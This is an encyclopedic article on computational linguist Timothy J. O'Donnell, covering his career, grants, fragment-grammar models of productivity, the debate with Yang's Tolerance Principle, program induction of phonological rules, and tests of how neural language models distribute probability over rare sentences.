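# Timothy J. O'Donnell: career, main works and research group

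## From speech technology to Harvard, MIT and McGill

Timothy J. O'Donnell is a computational linguist and cognitive scientist at McGill University in Montréal. He is also a core academic member of Mila, the Québec artificial intelligence institute, where he holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research post funded by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. He studies generalization in language. Every speaker has heard only a finite sample of a language, yet can understand and form new words and sentences and can tell that certain others are not possible. O'Donnell builds mathematical models of how people might do this and tests them against data from children and adults. In recent years he has also studied similar questions in computer systems trained on text.

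### The question and its terms

In the lecture slides *Linguistic Productivity, Compositionality, and Incremental Processing*, O'Donnell (2023) named the three properties in the title as targets for the study of language.

Productivity is the ability to form and understand new words and sentences while rejecting ill-formed ones. English speakers attach *-ness* to almost any adjective, so listeners easily understand "pine-scentedness" and even "Lady-Gagaesqueness", two coinages from *Productivity, Reuse, and Competition between Generalizations*, an abstract O'Donnell wrote at MIT. The suffix *-ity* is also common, in words like "scarcity" and "normality", but nobody says "pine-scentedity". Children hear plenty of words with each suffix and somehow learn, without being told, which one can be used freely to form new words.

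Compositionality is the property that the meaning of a phrase comes from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words but mean different things because the words combine differently. The principle does not specify what counts as a part. According to the entry *Compositionality* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, "sleeps" may be one unit or may divide into "sleep" plus present tense, and a frozen expression such as "a lot of" may be a single unit. Much of O'Donnell's early work is about how large these units are.

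Incremental processing means interpreting each word as soon as it arrives, using the information available then. A listener who hears "she buttered the" already expects a word like "toast".

O'Donnell's models mostly rest on Bayesian inference, which means choosing among hypotheses by weighing how plausible each was beforehand and how well it predicts the data. In symbols, for a hypothesis *h* and data *d*,

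P(*h* | *d*) ∝ P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*).

The left side is the probability of the hypothesis given the data. The right side is the probability of the data under the hypothesis times the hypothesis's prior probability. Suppose someone on a bad telephone line says either "recognize speech" or "wreck a nice beach". The sound fits "wreck a nice beach" twice as well, but in a conversation about computers, "recognize speech" was a hundred times more likely before the listener heard the sound. The listener should therefore favour "recognize speech" by fifty to one.

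The same arithmetic suggests an answer to the puzzle about suffixes. If *-ity* attached freely to any adjective, a child should keep hearing new *-ity* words of every kind. When years pass without them, that hypothesis becomes less likely, even though nobody has ever corrected the child. The calculation shows that a child could learn what a language forbids from hearing only what it allows, though whether real children reason this way is an empirical question.

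A language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, usually by predicting each unit from those before it. In current systems the unit is a token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A phone keyboard uses a small language model to suggest "tomorrow" or "soon" after "see you". To calculate the probability of a whole sentence, the model multiplies together the probabilities of its units, each given the units before it. O'Donnell uses language models to estimate how predictable a word is for a human reader, and he also studies them as learners whose generalizations may or may not resemble a person's.

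### Speech technology, Edinburgh and Harvard

According to O'Donnell's CV (2022), he started in industry while still an undergraduate, working on speech synthesis, the conversion of text into speech, as a development assistant at Eloquent Technology in Ithaca, New York, from 1997 to 1999. In 1999 he took a BA in linguistics, with a concentration in cognitive studies, at Cornell University, also in Ithaca. He then spent two years working on speech recognition as a development engineer at Lernout and Hauspie in Boston and in Wemmel, Belgium. Much like the listener on the bad line, recognizers of that period combined a score for how well a phrase fitted the sound with a language model's estimate of how likely the phrase was. An engineer in that job would have regularly encountered two of the tools O'Donnell later used, although they served a practical purpose there and involved no claim about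 how people recognize speech.

From 2001 to 2003 he was a research fellow in the Division of Informatics at the University of Edinburgh. In a 2003 conference paper, he, Jean Carletta and others described a software library produced in those years for handling layers of linguistic annotation on recordings. He returned to speech technology for two summer internships, in 2003 and 2005, at BBN Technologies in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

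In between, he moved toward psychology. In 2004 and 2005 he was a research assistant in Harvard's Cognitive Evolution Laboratory, where researchers compared human minds with those of other animals. With Marc Hauser and Tecumseh Fitch he published a 2005 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* on using mathematical models of language in experiments. He also supervised an undergraduate thesis on whether cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, can pick out words in a stream of speech, and he taught a Harvard course with the linguist Andrew Nevins on how to design a communication system. Like his later work, these projects combined formal theories of what a language is with experiments on who can learn it.

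O'Donnell received his PhD in psychology from Harvard in 2011. The dissertation, *Productivity and Reuse in Language*, is about what speakers store in memory and what they build afresh, and he later turned it into a book. He had worked as a graduate student in the laboratory of Jesse Snedeker, and the Snedeker Lab still lists him among its alumni. O'Donnell names five committee members in his CV, and between them they covered most of what the topic needed:

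- Jesse Snedeker is a developmental psychologist who studies how children learn language and how they understand sentences as they hear them.
- Steven Pinker had argued for a division of labour in the mind. On his account speakers make regular forms such as "walked" by rule and retrieve irregular ones such as "went" from memory.
- Joshua Tenenbaum, at MIT, is a leading advocate of Bayesian models of the mind, above all of how people learn so much from a few examples.
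- Mark Johnson is a computational linguist who works on statistical grammars, including grammars that keep whole pieces of structure for later use.
- Noah Goodman works on probabilistic programs, computer programs that make random choices and so define a probability distribution over their outputs, as models of thought.

The question mattered most for Pinker's position. If rules and memory are separate systems, a theory has to say which forms belong to each, and *-ity* is awkward because the words are visibly made of parts but the pattern does not extend freely. Johnson, Tenenbaum and Goodman had the mathematics for treating the boundary as something a learner infers. Snedeker, Tenenbaum and Goodman, three of the five, also co-authored a conference paper with the same title as the dissertation, *Productivity and Reuse in Language* (2011). The Cognitive Science Society gave O'Donnell its computational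 modelling prize for language that year.

In 2010 and 2011, O'Donnell also gave tutorials on probabilistic models of cognition with Goodman, Tenenbaum and a group working on Church, a programming language for writing such models. He is a co-author of the online textbook with the same name as the tutorials.

### MIT

After his doctorate, O'Donnell moved to MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences, where he was a postdoctoral fellow from 2011 to 2015 and a research scientist in 2015 and 2016. The MIT Intelligence Initiative funded his first three years there through two fellowships. The first was on connecting computer science, psychology and linguistics, and he had an adviser from each field: Regina Barzilay in computer science, Edward Gibson, who studies how people process sentences, and the linguist Irene Heim, a founder of modern formal semantics. Tenenbaum advised him on the second,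 which was on representation and inference in natural language. MIT Press published the book, also called *Productivity and Reuse in Language*, in 2015, while he was still a postdoctoral fellow.

O'Donnell also began to supervise, and nearly all the projects he lists for five MIT doctoral students are versions of his own question. Leon Bergen studied how a learner could tell a phrase that a verb requires ("put the book *on the table*") from one that only adds information ("read the book *on the train*"). Michelle Fullwood modelled how learners acquire words whose parts interleave, as in Arabic, where the consonants k-t-b appear with different vowels in *kataba* ("he wrote") and *kitāb* ("book"). Richard Futrell worked on phonotactics, the knowledge that lets an English speaker accept "blick" as a possible word but reject "bnick". Takashi Morita looked for statistical evidence that Japanese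 vocabulary falls into subclasses that a learner could discover. In 2015, Kevin Ellis started a project on the automatic discovery of sound rules, which was published in 2022.

O'Donnell also returned to speech here, in a project he supervised with James Glass. Their student Jackie Lee built a system to find words in raw sound without transcripts, a task closer to what an infant does than anything required of commercial speech recognizers in the 1990s.

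### McGill and Mila

In January 2016 O'Donnell gave a colloquium at McGill, which McLing, the linguistics department's blog, announced under the title *Productivity and Reuse in Language*. A year later he was on the faculty, and McLing's *Welcome Tim O'Donnell* described his special interest in the balance between creating new expressions and conservatively reusing old ones. He became an associate member of the School of Computer Science the same year and now co-directs the Montréal Computational and Quantitative Linguistics Laboratory.

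McGill named O'Donnell a William Dawson Scholar in 2018. The university gives this award to assistant and associate professors whom it expects to lead their fields, and McGill University's *William Dawson Scholars* compares it to a Tier 2 Canada Research Chair, the national award for researchers at that stage. A term lasts five years, and the university can renew it once. O'Donnell's project was titled "Towards Robust Generalization in Language Models via Linguistics". He was one of eighteen Dawson Scholars in the 2023 round, which McGill Reporter covered in *Provost honours 43 professors with distinguished distinctions*. His second term runs from 1 May 2023 to 30 April 2028, according to McGill University's list.

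His place at Mila grew in step. He was an associate member from 2018 and became a core member in 2020, the year of his Canada CIFAR AI Chair. That round brought in nine McGill researchers, and an international committee with members from universities and from companies such as Google and Microsoft reviewed the applications, according to McGill Reporter's *Nine McGill researchers selected in newest round of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*. The chair came with $500,000 for 2020 to 2025. It was the largest of the grants that O'Donnell reported as principal investigator up to August 2022:

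| Funder | Term | Sum | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council | 2018–2024 | $246,500 | Towards Robust Unsupervised Language Learning |
| McGill University (Dawson Scholar) | 2018–2023 | $125,000 | Towards Robust Generalization in Language Models via Linguistics |
| Fonds de recherche du Québec, Société et culture | 2018–2021 | $56,545 | Testing Theories of Linguistic Productivity |
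| Mitacs, with Thales Canada | 2018–2019 | $30,000 | Natural Language Understanding and Generation |
| Microsoft Research Montréal and Mila | 2019–2020 | $54,000 | Compositionality and systematic generalization for natural language representations |
| CIFAR | 2020–2025 | $500,000 | AI Chair |
| Mitacs, with ServiceNow Research | 2020 | $30,000 | Compositionality and semantic parsing |
| Canada Foundation for Innovation | 2021–2022 | $475,941 | Computing infrastructure for integrating machine learning and linguistics |

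The grants total about $1.5 million, though O'Donnell shared several with co-investigators, including his McGill colleague Siva Reddy on the infrastructure award. Their titles also show where his work was heading. The Québec grant is for the problem he addressed in his dissertation, while the Microsoft money was for work toward systematic generalization in machines, meaning the correct use of a learned pattern on new combinations of familiar parts.

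CIFAR has since renewed the chair. Davidson (2026), in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*, lists O'Donnell among five renewals at Mila on 21 May 2026. The $24 million covers 42 new and renewed chairs across Canada, and CIFAR did not publish the amount for each chair.

Sources disagree on O'Donnell's academic rank. McGill University's newsroom profile and linguistics department list him as an associate professor, as does CIFAR's *Timothy O'Donnell*. His own web page and Mila's *Timothy O'Donnell* list him as an assistant professor. McGill employs him, so its listing is more reliable, and the two pages with the lower rank are most likely out of date. None of these sources dates the promotion, but it probably came after 31 August 2022, since his CV of that date lists him as an assistant professor.

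Since 2022 he has directed McGill's interdisciplinary Cognitive Science Program, after five years representing the linguists on its committee. He has regularly taught courses there in computational linguistics and probabilistic programming.

### Music

Some of O'Donnell's research is about music. With Pinker and many others, he co-wrote "Universality and diversity in human song", a 2019 article in *Science* that reported music in every society the team examined. A longer collaboration, with the musicologist Martin Rohrmeier, began no later than a junior research fellowship on musical syntax at the Technische Universität Dresden in 2015 and 2016. The two supervised work on jazz harmony by Daniel Harasim, a doctoral student in Lausanne. The idea is that chords, like words, group into phrases inside larger phrases, so a grammar can describe a tune's chord sequence and a program can recover the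 grouping. The three published a general method for this in 2018. In 2019 they reported that such grammars do better when they take rhythm into account, and in 2020, with two other colleagues, they released the Jazz Harmony Treebank, a collection of chord sequences with the groupings marked.

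## Fragment grammars: what a speaker stores and what a speaker builds

The suffixes *-ness* and *-ity* differ only in degree, since speakers use *-ness* freely but also coin words in *-ity* after certain other endings, such as *-able* and *-ic*. A third ending, *-th*, yields hardly any new words. English has "warmth", "width" and "depth" but, as O'Donnell notes, no "coolth". A child who hears "warmth" has much the same evidence for a suffix as one who hears "cheapness", and has to work out from the words alone whether the ending can form new words or is just shared by a few memorized ones.

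O'Donnell's 2011 dissertation and his 2015 book address this problem. He proposes that the learner solves it case by case, through Bayesian inference. In their 2011 conference paper, O'Donnell and his co-authors explain that the learner faces a trade-off because probabilities must add up to one. A learner who expects new words in *-th* has to reserve some probability for them, which leaves less for "warmth" and "depth". Expecting only the old words makes the learner better at predicting those, but leaves no probability for new ones.

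### How the model works

In *Fragment Grammars*, O'Donnell, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2009) wrote the model as a program in Church, a probabilistic programming language. The model starts from an ordinary grammar, a list of rules for building larger units out of smaller ones. One rule allows a noun to consist of an adjective plus *-ity*, another allows an adjective to consist of a verb plus *-able*, and a third allows the verb to be "agree". Together they give a tree for "agreeability". The probability of the tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules. Such a grammar does not store trees that have already been built, so building the thousandth "agreeability" takes as many choices as building the first.

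The next ingredient is a store of earlier results. Programmers often save the output of a calculation to avoid repeating it, a technique called memoization. O'Donnell and his co-authors use a random version. Each time the program needs a noun, it either takes one from the store or builds a new one with the rules and adds that to the store. Suppose the program has used the store *N* times so far, that the store holds *K* distinct items, and that item *i* accounts for *n*ᵢ of the uses. The chances then follow the Pitman–Yor process, a standard tool of Bayesian statistics:

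P(reuse item *i*) = (*n*ᵢ − *a*) / (*N* + *b*)

P(build something new) = (*aK* + *b*) / (*N* + *b*)

The parameter *a* lies between 0 and 1, and *b* sets how easily the store grows at the start. The first formula makes an item more likely to be reused the more often it has been used. The second makes a new item more likely as the number of different items in the store grows.

Mark Johnson, Thomas Griffiths and Sharon Goldwater had already combined rules with such a store in 2007. Their adaptor grammars store only complete subtrees, with every slot filled. An adaptor grammar can store "agreeability" but not "any adjective plus *-ness*" as a reusable piece, so it has to use the underlying rules for a new word.

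Fragment grammars remove that restriction by adding one more random choice. When the program builds a new item to store, it tosses a coin at each slot to decide whether to fill the slot permanently or leave it open to be filled anew at each use. The same tree can thus yield the whole word "agreeability", the piece "[verb]-ability" with room for any verb, or the very general "[adjective]-ity". The program learns a separate bias for the coin at each slot, so it can learn that a certain position in a certain rule usually stays open.

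So far this describes how a known set of pieces produces words. A learner has the reverse problem, since the words are there to hear and the pieces are not. By Bayes' rule,

P(pieces | words) ∝ P(words | pieces) × P(pieces).

The last term favours a small store of pieces that are reused often. The term before it favours pieces from which a speaker can produce the observed words in few choices. The two conflict because very small pieces can be reused in many words, but a speaker then needs many choices to produce each word. Storing whole words reduces this to one choice per word, but fills the store with items that have little other use.

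In a small example from the 2009 report, the best thing to store depends on what the learner hears. If the learner hears "a chef" three times, it is better to store the whole phrase, because the learner then chooses "a" and "chef" once each instead of three times. If the learner hears "a chef", "a soup" and "a omelet" (the toy grammar has no "an"), it is better to store "a [noun]", which covers all three, because three whole phrases would share nothing.

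Nobody can check every possible store, so the program searches by sampling. It removes its current analysis of one expression, proposes another based on its analyses of all the others, accepts or rejects the proposal by comparing probabilities, and moves on to the next expression. In 78,838 sentences from recorded telephone conversations, it found many pieces larger than a single rule but smaller than a sentence.

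### Why variety signals productivity

An invented example shows how the Pitman–Yor rule uses evidence. Let *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, and suppose the store has supplied ten words. If all ten were the same word, then *K* = 1 and the chance of building something new is (0.5 + 1)/11 = 1.5/11, or about 14%. If all ten were different, then *K* = 10 and the chance is (5 + 1)/11 = 6/11, or about 55%. The chance is higher in the second case because a learner who has kept hearing new words has good reason to expect another.

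The suffixes *-th* and *-ness* differ in much this way. Words in *-th* are few and speakers use them constantly, so a learner does best to store them whole. Many words in *-ness* are rare, and storing each one separately would be wasteful. A single stored piece with an open slot for the adjective covers all the *-ness* words, including those nobody has said yet.

Linguists already had a similar rule of thumb from Harald Baayen, who measured the productivity of a suffix by the proportion of words that occur exactly once in a large corpus. In slides for a July 2015 talk, O'Donnell argued that fragment grammars explain why this works. Most words that speakers build on the spot will be rare, so a suffix in active use will appear in many words that occur only once. For single suffixes, the model behaves roughly as if it were counting such words, though no such count is built into it.

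The slides also offer an explanation for why speakers say "went" rather than "goed". A stored "went" expresses only the past of "go", so all its probability falls on that one case, while the regular rule spreads its probability over every verb in the language. Linguists had long treated the preference for specific forms over general ones as a principle in its own right, the Elsewhere Condition, but in O'Donnell's model it follows from how the probabilities are distributed.

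### Two tests on English, and one on invented syllables

The 2011 paper tests the model on the English past tense and on English derivational suffixes, which make new words out of old ones, and the book covers the same two areas. They make a good pair because in the past tense one rule applies almost everywhere and the irregular patterns hardly spread, while the suffixes vary gradually in how widely they apply, from *-ness* down to *-th*.

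O'Donnell and his co-authors gave the same trees to fragment grammars and to four rival models, each a version of an older idea about memory. One builds everything from the smallest parts. Another, an adaptor grammar, stores every form whole after its first use. The remaining two store all fragments of every form and differ only in how they weight the fragments.

For the past tense, the team took verbs from the same collection of telephone conversations, leaving out "be", "have" and "do". Each tree paired a verb stem with its inflection but didn't include the verb's sound, so no model could use the resemblance between "sing" and "ring". The team measured the log odds that each model would inflect a verb correctly, counting the regular ending as correct for new verbs. The store-everything model did well on verbs in its training data but generalized less well than fragment grammars. One of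 the two all-fragments models handled regular and new verbs but failed on irregular ones. Fragment grammars had the best results across regular, irregular and new verbs combined.

Children go through a stage of saying "goed" after they have already used "went". In a follow-up study, O'Donnell and the same co-authors reported that only fragment grammars reproduced both the low but substantial rate of these errors and children's gradual improvement in using the regular rule.

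The suffix data came from CELEX, a database of English words from dictionaries and newswire. After the team corrected about 10,000 analyses by hand, the data contained 338 suffixes, over 25,000 different words and more than 7.2 million occurrences. The first two measures in the table, P and P*, are Baayen's. P estimates the chance that a word with a given suffix is new, and P* estimates the chance that a new word has that suffix. The third measure concerns which suffixes tend to follow others in a word.

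| Model | Correlation with P | Correlation with P* | Correlation with suffix order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment grammar | 0.907 | 0.662 | 0.568 |
| Build everything | −0.0003 | 0.480 | 0.275 |
| Store everything (adaptor grammar) | 0.692 | 0.568 | 0.424 |
| Store all fragments, weighted by frequency | 0.346 | 0.402 | 0.452 |
| Store all fragments, equal weight per node | 0.143 | 0.500 | 0.431 |

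Fragment grammars come first in every column, by a wide margin in the first and smaller margins in the other two. The first column's correlation of 0.907 is with P, a statistic about rare words in a corpus. It shows that the model recovers a measure linguists respect, which is weaker evidence than a match with what speakers accept or coin.

By one count that O'Donnell cites, 43 English suffixes could form 663 pairs, but only 50 of these occur. On average, the more productive suffix comes further from the stem, as *-ness* does in "pretentiousness". Fragment grammars predict this order because less productive suffixes mostly sit inside stored words, while a productive one can attach to any word, stored or not. Some combinations, such as *-able* with *-ity*, break the pattern. When speakers are offered invented words, they prefer "depulsiveness" to "depulsivity", as expected, but "remortibility"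 to "remortibleness". A fragment grammar can allow for this exception by storing *-able* and *-ity* together as one piece with an open slot in front, which neither a pure rule system nor a list of whole words can do.

The 2009 report adds an experiment with adults. O'Donnell and colleagues played 308 participants two-syllable nonsense sequences and varied how many different syllables appeared in each position, in nine ratios from 1:36 to 36:1. If the first syllable never changes and the second always does, the model stores a piece with a fixed beginning and an open end, so a new ending should sound more acceptable than a new beginning. Participants then chose between sequences with a new beginning and sequences with a new ending. The model's predictions correlated with their choices at 0.97.

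The fit is impressive, with two reservations. Participants in every condition leaned toward new first syllables, perhaps because English speakers are used to a changing stem before a fixed suffix. The model had no such bias, but a constant shift like this doesn't affect a correlation. The team also ran no rival models on this task, and another model that tracked variety in each position might have done as well.

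### Yang's Tolerance Principle

The main rival theory came out a year after O'Donnell's book, from the same publisher. In *The Price of Linguistic Productivity* (2016), Yang, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that child language shows a categorical line between rules and exceptions. The Tolerance Principle says where the line falls. A rule that could apply to *N* items is productive if and only if the number of exceptions, *e*, satisfies

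*e* ≤ *N* / ln *N*.

For *N* = 100 the limit is 21.7, so the rule holds with up to 21 exceptions. The tolerable share of exceptions shrinks as vocabulary grows, from 40% of 10 items to about 14% of 1,000, which would make rules easier to learn from a small vocabulary.

Yang, in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, derives the formula from the time it takes to find a word. Suppose a speaker with a rule must first run through the list of exceptions, most frequent first. Every regular word then waits for *e* checks, and the average time is

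(*e*/*N*) × (*e*/ln *e*) + (1 − *e*/*N*) × *e*.

The alternative is to have no rule and search one list of all *N* words. If word frequencies follow Zipf's law, by which the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on, that search takes about *N*/ln *N* steps on average. The two times are equal when *e* is roughly *N*/ln *N*, and with fewer exceptions the rule is faster. In a corpus of five million words of speech to children, Yang counts 1,022 verbs in the past tense, of which 127 are irregular. The limit for 1,022 verbs is about 147, so having the *-ed* rule is faster than searching the list.

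Yang's theory needs only two counts, and experimenters have tested its sharp predictions on young learners. Schuler, Yang and Newport taught children nine invented nouns, for which the limit on exceptions is just over four. Almost all the children extended a plural ending to new nouns when five of the nine shared it and four were exceptions, but none did when three shared it and six were exceptions. For 16 sentences the limit is 5.77, and Emond and Shi found that 14-month-olds learned a word-order pattern from 16 sentences with five exceptions but not from 16 with six.

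These experiments support Yang's limit of four more than the reasoning behind it, and Yang acknowledges that the formula works better than it should. For nine nouns, the exact calculation gives a limit of three. The children followed the limit of four, which comes from an approximation that is poor for small numbers. In one condition, the regular nouns were also the most frequent, so a plain list would have been faster than a rule, but the children still formed the rule.

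### Where the two theories disagree

Fragment grammars treat productivity as a matter of degree, and their estimates depend on both the number of different words and how often each occurs. The Tolerance Principle classifies a rule as either productive or not, and counts each word once, however often it occurs. Degrees seem a more natural way to describe a suffix like *-ity*, which is productive in some contexts but not in others. In such cases, Yang divides the words into classes and applies the test again within each. Once the other nouns are sorted by gender and final sound, this method correctly identifies *-s* as the default German plural, even though only about 3% of common nouns take it. The classes need independent justification, as Yang acknowledges.

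Yang objects that probabilistic models in general tie productivity to the most common pattern, and so can't account for gaps, where speakers have no acceptable form of a word. Many English speakers, for example, have no participle for "stride" and balk at "stridden", but a probabilistic model would always rank some form highest. The objection about common patterns does not fit fragment grammars well, because they also respond to variety. The objection about gaps is harder to answer, and neither of O'Donnell's two English tests covered them.

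Yang and O'Donnell also disagree about what the learner optimizes. Yang's learner minimizes processing time, and he assumes the Elsewhere Condition from the start, as a claim about the order in which the mind looks things up. In their 2011 paper, O'Donnell and his co-authors explicitly set aside a trade-off between computing time and storage space. Their learner balances predictions of novelty against predictions of reuse, and the Elsewhere Condition follows as a result. In a 2018 reply to commentators, Yang criticized Bayesian models whose proponents disclaim psychological reality, though he didn't name O'Donnell. The criticism has some force against O'Donnell's book, which describes what an optimal learner would infer but leaves open how a child's mind does it. But Yang also says that nobody knows how the brain could implement his own Tolerance Principle.

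Braginsky (2018), working at MIT, built directly comparable versions of the two theories in *Evaluating models of productivity in language acquisition*. Braginsky found that their predictions differ systematically in some domains and under some parameter settings, then compared them with published findings on children. The published abstract does not report which theory fit better, but the differing predictions show that the theories are more than two notations for one idea and that data could in principle decide between them.

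A 2025 experiment by Jarosz and colleagues, cited in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026), found that adults' generalizations depended on both the number of different words and the number of repetitions. This complicates Yang's account, in which only the number of different words matters, but doesn't settle the question in O'Donnell's favor. Yang already accepts that adults in such experiments tend to match frequencies, whereas children form rules.

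Friedman and colleagues then tested the principle on BabyBERTa, a small language model designed to learn from about as much text as a child hears. They trained many copies on strings of three made-up words followed by the same three in a different order. Most strings swapped the first two words, and the exceptions swapped the last two. If the Tolerance Principle held, accuracy on new words should have dropped sharply once the exceptions passed *N*/ln *N*. In six statistical tests, the researchers found no significant drop at that point, and accuracy often stayed high well beyond it. More repetition also let the model learn from fewer sentences. After four passes through the data, it had learned nothing from 4,000 sentences or fewer, even without exceptions, but after ten passes it had learned something from 2,000.

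An infant who can learn from 16 sentences is clearly a different sort of learner, so the result is weak evidence about children. It does count against Yang's broader claim that the principle applies to any learning of rules with exceptions. It also gives fragment grammars little support. If each pass counts as hearing the same sentences again, the Pitman–Yor rule would make a learner less likely to expect something new, but BabyBERTa generalized better.

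## Learning sound rules from few examples, and testing neural language models

An infant and BabyBERTa differ partly in inductive bias, the tendency of any learning system to favour some generalizations over others that fit the same data equally well. O'Donnell has studied this bias by building a system with colleagues at MIT and Cornell that has strong, explicit biases taken from linguistics. He has also worked with students and other colleagues to test neural networks, whose biases are implicit.

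### A grammar as a short program

English speakers pronounce the plural ending as *s* in "cats", as *z* in "dogs" and as a vowel plus *z* in "horses". Linguists account for all three with a single suffix, *z*, and rules that change it after certain sounds. Phonology students learn to find such analyses by solving textbook puzzles. Each puzzle lists words of an unfamiliar language with their meanings, and the student works out the stems, affixes and rules.

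*Synthesizing theories of human language with Bayesian program induction* (Ellis, Albright and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that solves these puzzles. O'Donnell was the senior author. According to *AI that can learn the patterns of human language* (Zewe, 2022), Kevin Ellis first learned about the subject in an MIT class that O'Donnell and Adam Albright taught together.

The system treats a grammar as a short computer program. The program takes a meaning such as "horn, plural", looks up the stem and any prefix or suffix in a lexicon, joins them, and passes the result through an ordered list of sound rules. The system searches for the rules and lexicon that maximize

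P(rules) × P(lexicon),

on the condition that, for every word in the puzzle,

rules(prefix + stem + suffix) = the observed word.

Both probabilities fall as rules and word parts get longer, so the best grammar is the shortest one that reproduces the data. An extra rule makes the grammar longer, but it is worth having if it lets one stem cover several forms. When a few examples fit many grammars, the researchers map the trade-off between small rules and affixes and short stems. The stems must contain whatever the rules and affixes don't explain, so short stems indicate a close fit.

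In slides for a February 2023 talk, O'Donnell worked through a Polish puzzle. The word for "horn" is *ruk* in the singular and *rogi* in the plural. The stem can't be *ruk*, because a rule turning *k* into *g* before the plural *-i* would wrongly change *sok* ("juice"), whose plural is *soki*, and a rule turning *u* into *o* would wrongly change *trup* ("corpse"), whose plural is *trupi*. The system infers the stem *rog*, the suffix *-i* and two rules. One turns *o* into *u* before a voiced consonant at the end of a word, unless the consonant is a nasal such as *m*. (Speakers vibrate their vocal cords to make voiced consonants such as *g*, but not to make *k*.) The other removes the voicing from consonants such as *g*, *b* and *d* at the end of a word.

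| Step | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| Join stem and suffix | rog | rogi |
| Turn *o* into *u* before a final voiced consonant | rug | rogi |
| Remove voicing from the final consonant | ruk | rogi |

The plural ends in a vowel, so neither rule applies to it. The order of the rules matters for the singular. If devoicing came first, *rog* would become *rok*, which doesn't end in a voiced consonant. The vowel rule then wouldn't apply, and the grammar would predict *rok* instead of *ruk*. In the word for "salt" (singular *sul*, plural *soli*), only the vowel rule changes the singular, because the devoicing rule doesn't cover *l*.

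The space of possible programs is infinite. For small puzzles, a solver can check every grammar up to a set size and return the best. This is too slow for larger puzzles, so the system starts with an empty grammar, finds words that the current grammar gets wrong, searches for the smallest change that accounts for them, and repeats. This method may not find the best grammar overall, but it can find much larger grammars. Solutions took 3.6 hours on average.

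### How well it did

The researchers took 70 puzzles in 58 languages from three textbooks. They scored the system mainly on its lexicon, because several sets of rules can fit the same data while the correct stems are usually clear. It found the whole lexicon in 60% of the puzzles and most of it in 79%. They also graded the rules by hand in 15 randomly chosen puzzles, and when the lexicon was fully correct, the rules nearly always were too. The sample was small, and Albright, the linguist they consulted for the grading, was a co-author. In the paper, 60% is the share of puzzles with a fully correct lexicon, though Zewe, writing for MIT's news office, gives it as the share with correct rules.

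An earlier program, SyPhon, works in minutes but fails on 76% of the same puzzles, partly because it excludes rules that act at a distance. In his slides, O'Donnell called the new system the most successful learner of sound rules published so far and compared its partial solutions to those of students doing the same exercises.

Solving the puzzles is much easier than learning a language. Each has at most a few hundred words, which the textbook authors chose to bring out a few patterns, and every word comes with its meaning and grammatical form. The system can't handle words formed by copying syllables, as in Tagalog.

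The team also gave the system made-up words from experiments with infants. A learner who has heard "wofefe" and similar words should expect "mikaka" rather than "mikami", because its last two syllables are the same. The system learned this kind of pattern from a few examples when its rules could refer to syllables, but needed more when they could not.

### What the researchers supplied by hand

A critic could object that the system only finds rules within a framework that linguists spent decades designing. The researchers supplied the rule format, which Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle used in 1968 in *The Sound Pattern of English*, and a table describing each sound by features such as "voiced" and "nasal". For the infant experiments, they also added syllables, which the textbook version of the system lacked.

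Ellis and colleagues agree that their results depend on the right constraints, and they measured how much. The system did worse with a simpler set of sound features, taken from the first half of one of the textbooks. When it had no features and no rules that can act at a distance, it solved only the simplest puzzles. They argue that no learner succeeds from so little data without such constraints. In their view, children bring some constraints to the task and linguists bring more, so a model of either should state its assumptions and let others vary them.

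They also showed that the system could learn some of its own bias. Using O'Donnell's fragment grammars, it collected 21 reusable pieces of rules, or templates, from 30 of the puzzles without seeing the correct answers. Linguists already knew some of these, such as vowel harmony, in which a word's vowels come to resemble one another. When the system tried the hardest puzzles again with these templates, it solved on average 31% more of each puzzle.

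This answers part of the objection. The templates make some rules more probable than others, but they add no rule that the original format could not express. Another program-learning model from 2022 has much less built in. *One model for the learning of language* describes a learner that builds grammars from general computational operations, none of them specific to language. Its success suggests that a learner can discover some kinds of grammatical structure without a linguist's rule format, but does not show that the same learner could solve the Polish puzzle from two dozen words.

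### Rare sentences and nonsense

Neural language models have no such rule format and learn from far more text. O'Donnell and his co-authors tested models that were small or are now old, so the results do not measure the systems of late 2026.

One line of tests starts from a statistical consequence of productivity, that most good sentences are new to any listener. O'Donnell estimates in his slides that English probably has billions of easily understood ten-word sentences, while a child hears perhaps a few tens of millions of sentences of any length by the time it can speak. Each of these new sentences is very improbable, but together they make up a large share of what people say. There could also be more than 10³⁰ ten-word strings, nearly all of them nonsense. A good model has to give enough probability to unseen sentences and almost none to the nonsense.

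Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so researchers cannot check this directly. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, used an artificial language instead. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2, a design that OpenAI had published in 2019, on 1.5 million sentences from the web, and treated its output as a language whose probabilities they could calculate exactly. They then trained new models on sentences from this language and measured, for each test sentence *x*,

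error(*x*) = log P(*x* under the new model) − log P(*x* in the artificial language).

With natural logarithms, an error of −2 means that the model gives the sentence about a seventh of its true probability.

The new models were GPT-2s of three sizes, the smallest with about 110 million parameters, and an LSTM of similar size. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text in order and keeps a memory of what it has read. After training on a million sentences, the models gave most of the 500,000 test sentences too little probability, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. More data helped at first, but the improvement levelled off well before 30 million sentences.

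Some underestimation was certain, because any imperfect model has a negative average error on sentences drawn from the true language. That average is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. The findings that the error was larger for rarer sentences and that extra data did not remove it are more informative.

To find where the missing probability went, the researchers made up to 30 random changes to each test sentence by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. They found that GPT-2-medium assigned too much probability to the scrambled strings. O'Donnell concluded in the 2023 talk that neural language models are "too productive". They spread probability too evenly and do not properly separate rare sentences from near-impossible ones, a little like a speaker who accepts "pine-scentedity" as well as "pine-scentedness".

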